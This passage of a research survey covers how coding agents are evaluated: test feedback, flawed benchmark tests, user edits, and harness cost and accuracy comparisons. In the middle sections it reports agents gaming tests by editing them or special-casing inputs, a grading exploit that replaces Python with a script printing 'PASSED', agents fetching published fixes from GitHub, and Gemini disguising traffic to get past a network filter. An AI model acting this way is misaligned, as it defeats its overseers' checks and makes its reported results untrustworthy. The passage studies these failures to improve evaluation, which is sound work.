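| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64% | 67% | 62% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% | 13% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73% | 75% | 1% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7% | 6% | 26% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13% | 14% | 68% |

The two commercial agents lost an average of 1.25 points under the ban on execution, which is not significant. With 100 tasks per row, Lin and colleagues could rule out a gap of five points or more only for Codex on Verified. Claude Code did not fully obey the ban and started about 0.8 test runs per task. When the researchers blocked the commands on Verified, Claude Code solved 63% of the tasks, compared with 67% with unlimited execution.

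Execution had little room to help. On tasks that the commercial agents solved both with and without execution, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either setting. More than half of their runs contained just one edit. The agents' tests also often passed on wrong patches. On tasks that Claude Code failed in both settings, it had seen tests pass in 81% of the cases in which it ran any. For Codex, the figure was 100%. This measure is lenient because it counts a single passing run at any time after the first edit, whatever that run tested.

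The small open model did best when limited to one test run, scoring 14% on Lite and 17% on Verified. With unlimited runs, test output crowded its 65,000-token context window, and it produced patches for 50 Lite tasks, down from 74.

Another explanation is that the models remembered some of the answers. OpenAI got GPT-5.2 to reproduce the exact fix for one Verified task from a short hint, and a model that knows the fix doesn't need a test to find it. Lin and colleagues reply that the patches written with and without execution were rarely identical, and that Qwen's training ended before SWE-bench Verified appeared. These points don't rule out memorization, because a model can remember what a fix does without copying it word for word, and the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were drawn from a set that had been public since 2023. Qwen also solved too few tasks to show much about the effect of execution.

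### Feedback from the test that decides

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an agent built to fix failing tests in Meta's code. When the harness ran those tests after every edit and returned the output, the share of tasks solved in one attempt rose from 28.5% to 43.9%, and the median run grew from 6.8 steps to 12.2. Feedback from static analysis, which inspects code without running it, raised the share only to 34.1%.

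In Meta's experiment, the agent could see the results of the tests that scored it. On SWE-bench, agents have to guess what the scoring tests check, and a test they write from a wrong guess passes even though the patch is wrong. That probably explains much of the contrast, but Meta's model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, was also much weaker than the commercial ones and had more to gain.

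Dan and colleagues found that, for three open models on SWE-Bench Pro V2, runs that tested after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, with harness, programming language and length of run held constant. Doubling the odds turns a 90% chance into about 95%. The comparison is observational, so part of the difference may arise because agents more often reach a final test on easier tasks.

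### When a user changes the code

A test result also goes out of date when somebody else edits the code. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59.0% of recorded coding sessions included changes attributed to the user. Its benchmark, SWE-Touch, simulates a user who makes a small, plausible but wrong edit when the agent reaches the relevant code, and announces it in a message. The simulated user can make the edit up to three times. The researchers kept only edits that made the tests fail even with the correct fix in place.

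In the shop, a colleague might add two lines above the comparison, with a message that small orders can skip the discount code:

```
    if total <= BULK_THRESHOLD:
        return round(total, 2)
```

An order of exactly €100 now leaves the function before it reaches the corrected line 812.

On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, these edits lowered the resolve rate of nine models by an average of 7.7 points. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT-5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%, while Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 57.2% to 40.7%. The interruption itself did little harm, since the average for seven of the models changed by 0.1 points when the simulated user made a small edit that fitted the task.

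Running more tests did not by itself lead to recovery. Tan and colleagues looked at a sample of runs after the user's final edit. When the agent removed or replaced that edit, the median number of tests was one in both solved and unsolved runs. GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 each ran about four tests but acted against the edit in 90%, 60% and 80% of runs, respectively.

The shop example shows why the number of tests run matters so little. Tests for orders of €80 and €150 pass with the colleague's lines in place, so the agent could run a hundred like them and learn nothing. Only the €100 test fails, and it helps only if the agent reruns it after the colleague's edit, traces the failure to the new lines, and is willing to change what the user wrote. Of the runs that failed only because of the edits, 63.3% ended with the conflicting behaviour still in the code. Claude Opus 4.8 left it there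 much less often (17.2%), but 37.9% of its failures came from replacing it with something else that was wrong.

The simulated user is always wrong, but real users are sometimes right, so the 7.7 points are not an estimate of the losses in ordinary work. An agent trained to undo every user edit would do well in this setup but would be frustrating to work with.

### Tests that are too strict, too weak or unreliable

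A failed test can mean that the test is wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a particular implementation. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the issue never mentions, so a working fix without a function of that name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three bugs in the same function, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

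The 59.4% applies to tasks selected because a model kept failing them, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, which leaves about 15 tasks unsolved, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks. A good guess can overcome some of the flaws, but memory is the more worrying explanation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it recalled the Django release that had introduced a parameter the task didn't mention.

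Tests can also be too weak. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, they covered only the error paths of a new cache, so an implementation that never stored anything passed. When OpenAI audited that benchmark in 2026, engineers chose poor test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while OpenAI's agent-based review chose it in 4.1%. Weak tests are hard to notice because nothing fails. After this audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

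Flaky tests give different results on the same code, usually because they depend on timing, the network or the order in which they run. If each of 1,000 tests fails by chance once in 10,000 runs, about one full run in ten shows a false failure. An agent that treats that failure as real may try to fix correct code. Repeating the failed test a few times exposes most flaky tests, but not one that depends on the date, such as a test of a shop's winter sale, because its result stays the same all day.

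### Passing without fixing the bug

An agent can also make a test pass by changing the test or writing code that recognises it. To measure how often agents do this, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and made them impossible by altering the tests to contradict the description. The "one-off" version has a single wrong expected value, and the "conflicting" version has two checks that contradict each other. Agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a faulty one, so any pass counted as cheating.

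In the shop, a one-off change would make the employee's test expect 95.00 for a €100 order. The agent could edit that number, or it could add this to `order_total`:

```
    if total == 100:
        return 95.00
```

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. In one Django task, the tests required an error code to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects compare as equal to any string.

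Zhong and colleagues tried several remedies. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and stopped agents from editing them, but didn't stop special-casing. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from more than 85% to 1% on the conflicting puzzles, but only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench tasks. Letting the model report a faulty task and end the run reduced the rate further, to 9%, although this helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Matter's set-up agents also faked fewer packages when they had both a clear rule and a way to stop.

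The rates come from 2025 models and from tasks with no honest solution, so they don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary bugs. Some passes may also be misunderstandings. One agent explained that it was preserving backward compatibility, which is sometimes a good reason to keep odd behaviour. A simple ban on editing tests isn't enough, because changing the expected value in the shop's invoice test is part of the correct fix. A reviewer can approve that change only if the agent points it out.

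### How SWE-Bench Pro V2 changed its tests

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues released a revision of SWE-Bench Pro that deals with both faulty tests and cheating. Of the 731 public tasks, they repaired 391 and discarded 89:

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
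| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or container decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Of the 480 repairs, 223 changed only grading files, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary, so the total is not a count of unfair tasks.

The engineers almost never changed the hidden tests. If a test checked behaviour that the instructions left out, they added that behaviour to the instructions. In one task, the test required an app's name without its `.app` ending, but this requirement was missing from the instructions. A second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official solution then wrote a solution from the new text, and the repair counted only if that solution passed. The engineers chose not to write the new checks that weak tests needed, so they discarded nearly all the tasks with weak tests.

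The new grading procedure guards against the possibility that the agent may have tampered with its machine. Previously the tests ran on that machine, where a script could get full marks without touching the project's code by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED". Now the harness saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies it to a fresh copy and runs the tests there, which also exposes dependencies that an agent has faked outside the repository. The harness also restores the test files and sample data that the hidden tests use before running them. This helps honest agents too, because 44 runs in the old version failed only because the agent and the hidden tests had both changed the same sample file.

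During the task, the agent can reach only the model's own server. Dan and colleagues added this restriction after a leading model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% and Claude Haiku 5.5 resolved 87.2%. On the 51 hardest, they resolved 98.0% and 52.9%. Closing the network doesn't stop a model from reusing fixes it saw in training, and the scores still measure only what the hidden tests check.

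### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model whose patches were as acceptable as the human ones would score 100%.

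After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the passing patches. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't solve the problem, and the tests failed to catch these faults.

The 31 patches that had failed the tests covered 27 issues, and maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because a patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong. But METR's sample suggests that over-strict tests lowered these models' scores by less than the 59.4% might imply.

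METR stresses that its result doesn't show the limit of what the models can do, since the agents couldn't respond to reviews, as human contributors do. The maintainers also had no automated checks, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Nobody has repeated the study with the models of late 2026, which might do considerably better on style.

### What a pass is worth

Many developers think tests are the best check an agent has, because a test runs the code and doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of its own work. Others conclude from the evidence on cheating and rejected patches that passing tests has become a poor sign of good work. The two groups mostly have different tests in mind, and a small calculation shows the difference.

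Suppose 70% of an agent's patches are right, and a right patch passes a given test 98% of the time. Claude Code's 81% can serve as a rough figure for the share of wrong patches that pass a weak test. For a strong test, that share might be 10%.

| Test | Chance that the patch is right after a pass | Chance that the patch is right after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 74% | 20% |
| Strong | 96% | 5% |

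A pass on the weak test barely improves on the 70% the developer could have assumed without running anything. A failure is informative in both cases, so an agent has good reason to run even mediocre tests when they are quick. The sceptics are therefore right about tests an agent writes for its own patch, and more so if it could edit them afterwards. Their case is much weaker for a test that someone else wrote from the issue and that the agent has seen fail.

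Even strong tests leave out much of what maintainers care about. If the agent left line 812 alone and pasted a corrected copy of the discount code into the checkout page, every test of the checkout price would pass, but the shop's code would contain two versions of the same discount rule.

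## How harnesses differ and how much it matters

mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code can both take a model from the discount issue to a patch for line 812. mini-SWE-agent has only one tool, while Claude Code is a commercial product with 43. In 2026 several research groups ran the same models in different harnesses. The choice usually changed the cost of the work more than the number of tasks solved, with exceptions in both directions.

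### The main harnesses in late 2026

The table compares seven harnesses. Most entries come from the source code that Barbaste and colleagues examined in July 2026 and from the settings that Liu and Han (2026) list in *What Does a Harness Buy?* In all seven harnesses, the model uses shell commands to run tests and install packages.

| Harness | Edit tool | Shell | Packages and network | Long histories |
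|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Replaces a range of lines and checks the syntax (2024 version) | Yes | Through the shell | Keeps only recent output in full |
| mini-SWE-agent | None | The only tool | Through the shell; the harness limits only cost and steps | Shortens single outputs; the run ends when the window is full |
| OpenHands | File editor | Yes, plus a Python session | Also has a web browser | Records every step in a permanent log |
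| Claude Code | String replacement | Yes | Asks the user about commands such as `pip install`; can search the web | Summarises automatically |
| Codex CLI | `apply_patch` | Yes | Sandbox, fixed rules and a model that reviews requests; can search the web | Summarises automatically |
| OpenCode | String replacement or `apply_patch`, depending on the model | Yes | Also has a tool for fetching web pages | Drops old tool output, then summarises |
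| Pi | List of exact replacements | Yes | Through the shell | – |

Compaction is developers' term for automatically summarizing the older part of a conversation when the conversation nears a size limit. The harness replaces that part with the summary, and the model continues from there.

mini-SWE-agent is the extreme case of a harness with a single tool. SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode add a few typed tools, which have named fields such as a file path and the old text. OpenCode has eight, including the shell, two kinds of search and one for handing part of the job to a second agent. Claude Code and Codex are full products from companies that also train the models people normally use in them. Cursor is a full product too, but its developers, like Aider's, fit the edit format to models from several companies.

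A harness tuned to one company's models can work less well with another's. *kw-bench* (2026) describes a multi-document job that a model from neither Anthropic nor OpenAI carried out in four harnesses. Claude Code turned a PDF into page images, which suits Claude, and sent them again with every later call. Over the whole run, it returned 6.78 million characters of tool output to the model, compared with 3.75 million for Codex and 291,000 for OpenCode. The model also could not call Codex's patch and search tools over the connection it used.

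The products are also becoming more alike. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's names for hooks (commands that users attach to points in a run) and can import Claude Code sessions. OpenHands can run Claude Code or Codex inside itself. All eleven systems they studied rely on text search and file names to find code, rather than searching by similarity of meaning.

### The gap on SWE-bench Verified

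In 2025 the harness seemed to make a large difference. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent resolved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, while a harness with an edit tool resolved 63.2%. With Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 64.9% and 72.4%.

Guo and colleagues label the higher scores "SWE-agent + tools", which is probably a mistake. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4 with "tools", at 72.4%, separately from Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, at 66.6%. In *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Ganhotra (2024) identifies the matching "tools" entry for an older model as Anthropic's own submission. Anthropic built its harness around a string-replacement tool. If this reading is right, mini-SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 7.5 points below Anthropic's own harness and only 1.7 points below SWE-agent.

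The entries also differ in more than the harness, because different teams submitted them at different times. Developers have sometimes left out tasks that would not run on their machines. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. Even mini-SWE-agent has changed from picking commands out of the model's text to using tool calls, and SWE-bench warns that results from the earlier and later releases are not necessarily comparable.

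The gap narrowed with later models. Guo and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, 77.6% in OpenHands and 80.9% in Anthropic's own harness. In September 2026, the top three entries in Vals AI's ranking all ran in mini-SWE-agent, with models from three different companies, and scored between 96.2% and 97.0%.

### Seven models, three harnesses and a rerun

A fair comparison of harnesses has to keep the model fixed and measure how much scores vary between identical runs. Liu and Han did both in October 2026, running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode and then repeating many of the combinations unchanged. A difference between harnesses is only interesting if it is larger than the difference between a run and its rerun.

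They removed eight SWE-bench Verified tasks that need a public web service and split the rest into the 45 hardest, which annotators had expected to take an experienced engineer more than an hour, and the other 447. The agents could reach only the model and a store of packages. The first table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each combination solved, with one number per run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
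|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 | 19, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

Each of the three harnesses scores highest with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie for first with the remaining one. Averaged over all seven models, no two harnesses differ by more than 1.5 points, and all three differences could be due to chance.

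Four of the models also attempted the larger set:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 93.4% | 95.1% |

Averaged over these four models, Claude Code was 0.2 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Of the three harnesses, Claude Code sends the most text with every call and mini-SWE-agent the least, so this is strong evidence that the extra instructions and tools add little to the average resolve rate. The bound of about one point applies only to the average. For single models, the data mostly rule out differences above five points.

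Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.0 points higher in Claude Code, which its developer built for it, than in mini-SWE-agent, but the lead is not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The model's figures in the last row cover the 391 tasks that all three harnesses completed. Claude Code solved 11 of these tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed and failed 3 that mini-SWE-agent solved, a net gain of 8. On the 45 hard tasks, Claude Code had no lead.

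### How much two identical runs differ

Liu and Han call a task a flip if it passes in one run and fails in another. On the hard tasks, the median flip rate was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a change of harness, and 26% for a change of model. Two runs of the same model edited nearly the same files, whether or not the harness changed, while runs of different models had less overlap in the files they edited.

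Flips go in both directions and mostly cancel, but they limit what a comparison can show. If two runs of an unchanged set-up disagree on a share d of n tasks, the difference between their resolve rates has a standard deviation of roughly

√(d / n)

For d = 0.13, that is 5.4 points on 45 tasks and 1.7 points on 445. Liu and Han's exact calculation gives similar results. An experimenter would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time on 45 tasks, and a difference of about 5 points four times in five on 445 tasks.

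A single run can therefore mislead even on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode differed by 0.2 points in the first run and 3.4 points in the second. The second difference was statistically significant on its own, so anyone who had done only the second run would have reported a harness effect. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

Liu and Han also tested whether a harness reliably wins particular tasks. In 12 cases, a pair of harnesses disagreed on a task in both of two runs. The same harness won both times in 5 of these cases and the winner changed in 7, about what chance would produce.

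### Exceptions in both directions

OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, which is more than chance would explain. The likely reason is that OpenCode limits a single reply to 32,000 tokens and stops when the model reaches that limit. This ended 34 attempts in the middle of the model's reasoning, and 33 of them failed. Most had not changed any files. Claude Code's replies also hit its limit, in 52 attempts, but the harness then prompted the model to continue.

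Liu and Han tried two fixes, and neither produced a statistically significant gain. When they raised OpenCode's limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks, successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. When they instead gave OpenCode the prompt that Claude Code uses to continue, the pass rate on 41 tasks rose from 59% to 63%. The cut-off replies may therefore not be the whole explanation.

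With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led instead, solving 27 in each of two runs while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a gap of 14 points. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with the same model. Testing only one of these pairings would lead to the wrong conclusion about the other.

The effect of a model setting can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, mini-SWE-agent's score on the hard tasks fell by 11 points, while Claude Code's and OpenCode's scores stayed about the same.

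### What a harness costs

Costs differed more between harnesses than resolve rates did, though not for every model. The table gives the average cost of one attempt at a task, with a second number where Liu and Han reran the whole comparison.

| Model and task set | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard | ¥0.97, ¥1.06 | ¥0.56, ¥0.52 | ¥1.81, ¥2.09 | 3.2, 4.0 |
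| HY4-Preview, hard | ¥4.13, ¥3.20 | ¥2.41, ¥1.63 | ¥2.86, ¥2.42 | 1.7, 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard | ¥1.02 | ¥0.66 | ¥0.98 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hard | ¥0.35 | ¥0.41 | ¥0.31 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set | ¥0.148 | ¥0.147 | ¥0.143 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard | $0.39 | $0.39 | $0.42 | 1.08 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, a difference well within the noise, but a solved task cost ¥4.28 in Claude Code and ¥1.36 in OpenCode.

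A harness affects cost through the instructions and tool descriptions it sends with every call, what it keeps in the history, and how many calls the model makes. The instructions and tool descriptions alone take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. At GPT-6.2 Astra's cache prices, sending them with each of the nine calls that fixed the discount bug would cost about 22 cents in Claude Code and 1 cent in mini-SWE-agent.

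On longer tasks, the conversation history matters more. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the average call contained 75,000 input tokens in Claude Code and 35,000 in OpenCode, partly because Claude Code summarised the conversation only when it reached about 168,000 tokens, while OpenCode did so at 78,000. Claude Code also seems to keep the model's earlier reasoning in the history. The model made 88 calls per task in Claude Code and 55 in OpenCode, so the total input was more than three times as large in Claude Code.

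A light harness can still use many tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 141 calls per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. mini-SWE-agent has short instructions, but it never shortens the conversation, so it used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

Newer versions of a harness can also cost more without solving more. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code. It solved 34 of the hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in the current release, and cost 44% as much, largely because the old release does not turn on extended reasoning by default. They also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness with a fixed model and found that token use nearly doubled while the score did not rise significantly.

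### Other comparisons with the model held fixed

Dan and colleagues ran three open models on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The first two models scored about the same in every harness. Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi, which is too much to be chance. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between runs. The harness also affected token use more for one model than another. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, whereas GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every harness.

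A harness can also cause failures unrelated to the model. Pi and OpenCode installed a version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, on the agent's machine that differed from the one the grading program used. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with that version, and the grading program then crashed.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether a company's models do better in the company's own harness than in a neutral one, deepagents. The 80 tasks came from private code and from programming contests held after the models' training ended. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. The results don't rule out differences of up to about ten points for Claude and about seven for GPT-5.5.

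With Claude, the harnesses nearly tied overall, but Anthropic's trailed by 9.0 points on the repository tasks and led by 23.7 points on the 19 contest tasks. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the data and calls for a new experiment to test it.

*SWE-Compass* (2025) found similarly mixed results with older models. Of the five models it ran in both Claude Code and SWE-agent, two did better in Claude Code and three in SWE-agent. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex with METR's usual, simpler harnesses by estimating how long a task each agent can complete. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that the differences were not significant.

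Richer harnesses may hurt weaker models more on long sequences of work than on single tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests agents on chains of requests about the same repository, with each request in a new session. None of the four models tested completed more chains in Codex, OpenHands or Pi than in the simpler mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3-Flash did worse in all three richer harnesses, by up to 29 points in Codex, and more often broke code that had worked before. It showed no such weakness in Claude Code or OpenCode on Liu and Han's single tasks.

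### Agents that fetch the published fix

Liu and Han had to discard their early runs, in which the agents could use the internet. In 312 of 439 attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models (71%), the agent retrieved the official fix from GitHub, for example by downloading the pull request or the corrected file. In 310 of those, it then edited a file. Claude models did this in only 4 of 445 attempts.

Attempts that retrieved the fix passed 96% of the time, while those that never used the network passed 71%. Some of the difference may come from which tasks the agents looked up. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of SWE-Bench Pro in which blocking such access turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes.

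Agents' attempts to look up existing fixes vary between models and settings. On SWE-Bench Pro V2 with the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. In one run with the network closed, Gemini disguised a request to a package server as traffic to its own model, and the filter refused it. Looking up a fix is sensible in ordinary work, where the user wants the bug gone, but on a benchmark it makes the score meaningless as a measure of coding. An instruction in the prompt is weak protection, and both research groups closed the network.

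Open internet access can also create false differences between harnesses, since some have tools for searching the web and fetching pages while mini-SWE-agent has only the shell. Blocking access can create them too. OpenCode downloads its file-search program when it first needs it, so its file-search tools fail without a connection. Liu and Han installed the program in advance. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 11 points lower without the program, although a gap of that size on 45 tasks could be chance.

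### Why other studies report larger gaps

Published comparisons often show far larger effects than these. Liu and Han cite Yao and colleagues, who found a spread of 23.8 points among six harnesses, and Zheng and colleagues, who found a spread of 27.4 points among five. Most such comparisons use a single run of each combination.

Chance widens the gap between the best and worst harness, because the extremes tend to be the luckiest and unluckiest runs. If 13% of task outcomes change between identical runs, the highest and lowest of five runs of the same set-up will typically differ by about 8 points on 50 tasks and just under 3 points on 500. Bjarnason and colleagues ran unchanged set-ups ten times on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores varied by up to 6 points.

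A 27-point difference is too large to be chance, but it could come from a faulty connection between the harness and the benchmark. In Zheng and colleagues' study, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that connects it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a complete one.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found modest differences between harnesses in resolve rate but very large ones in token use. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 once each in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. OpenCode and OpenHands tied on resolve rate with each model. Goose was 2 points behind with Qwen and 8 points behind with MiniMax, and only the 8-point gap came near significance. Each harness failed in similar ways with both models. Goose tended to stop when stuck, OpenHands to submit wrong solutions or run out of turns, and OpenCode to run out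 of time.

Vats and Golev's main result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio is hard to believe. Goose's reported total with Qwen is roughly 750 tokens per turn, yet every call has to include the instructions, the tool descriptions and the task. In Liu and Han's runs, even the first call in mini-SWE-agent contained about 1,400 tokens. Goose's figure probably leaves out most of the text that Goose resends with each call. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one likely cause but still treat the ratio as robust. The ratio between OpenCode and OpenHands, which report their tokens in the same way, is 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

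Arjmandi made a similar mistake and corrected it. Some harnesses include cached tokens in their input count and others list them separately, but the August version of the study treated them all alike, which overstated the cost of some neutral-harness runs by a factor of five to eight. In the corrected version, the neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. The Claude figure remains doubtful because usage records are missing for 58 runs.

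Some large gaps between harnesses are probably real. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work such as looking things up and comparing them, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 25 of 77 tasks in Codex and 10 in Qwen Code, a gap several times what chance would normally produce. The tasks depend on live information, so how a harness reaches the web may matter more than it does for work in a local repository. With GPT-6 Sol the gap was only five tasks, and Codex had a higher reasoning setting.

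The strongest evidence for a large harness effect comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Guo and colleagues found in its public results that scores for 14 of 20 models varied by at least ten points between harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, whose developers use search to optimise the harness. Each score is based on five attempts per task, so chance explains little of the variation. However, Guo and colleagues caution that the submissions also differ in prompts, versions and budgets. Developers also have a reason to tune their harnesses to the benchmark's tasks because the ranking is public, and the gains may not carry over to other work.

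But tuning is not the only possible cause. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex, its developer's own harness. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B once in each of their three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. It solved 19 in mini-SWE-agent and 20 in each of the other two, but a ten-point difference could easily go undetected in a test this small.
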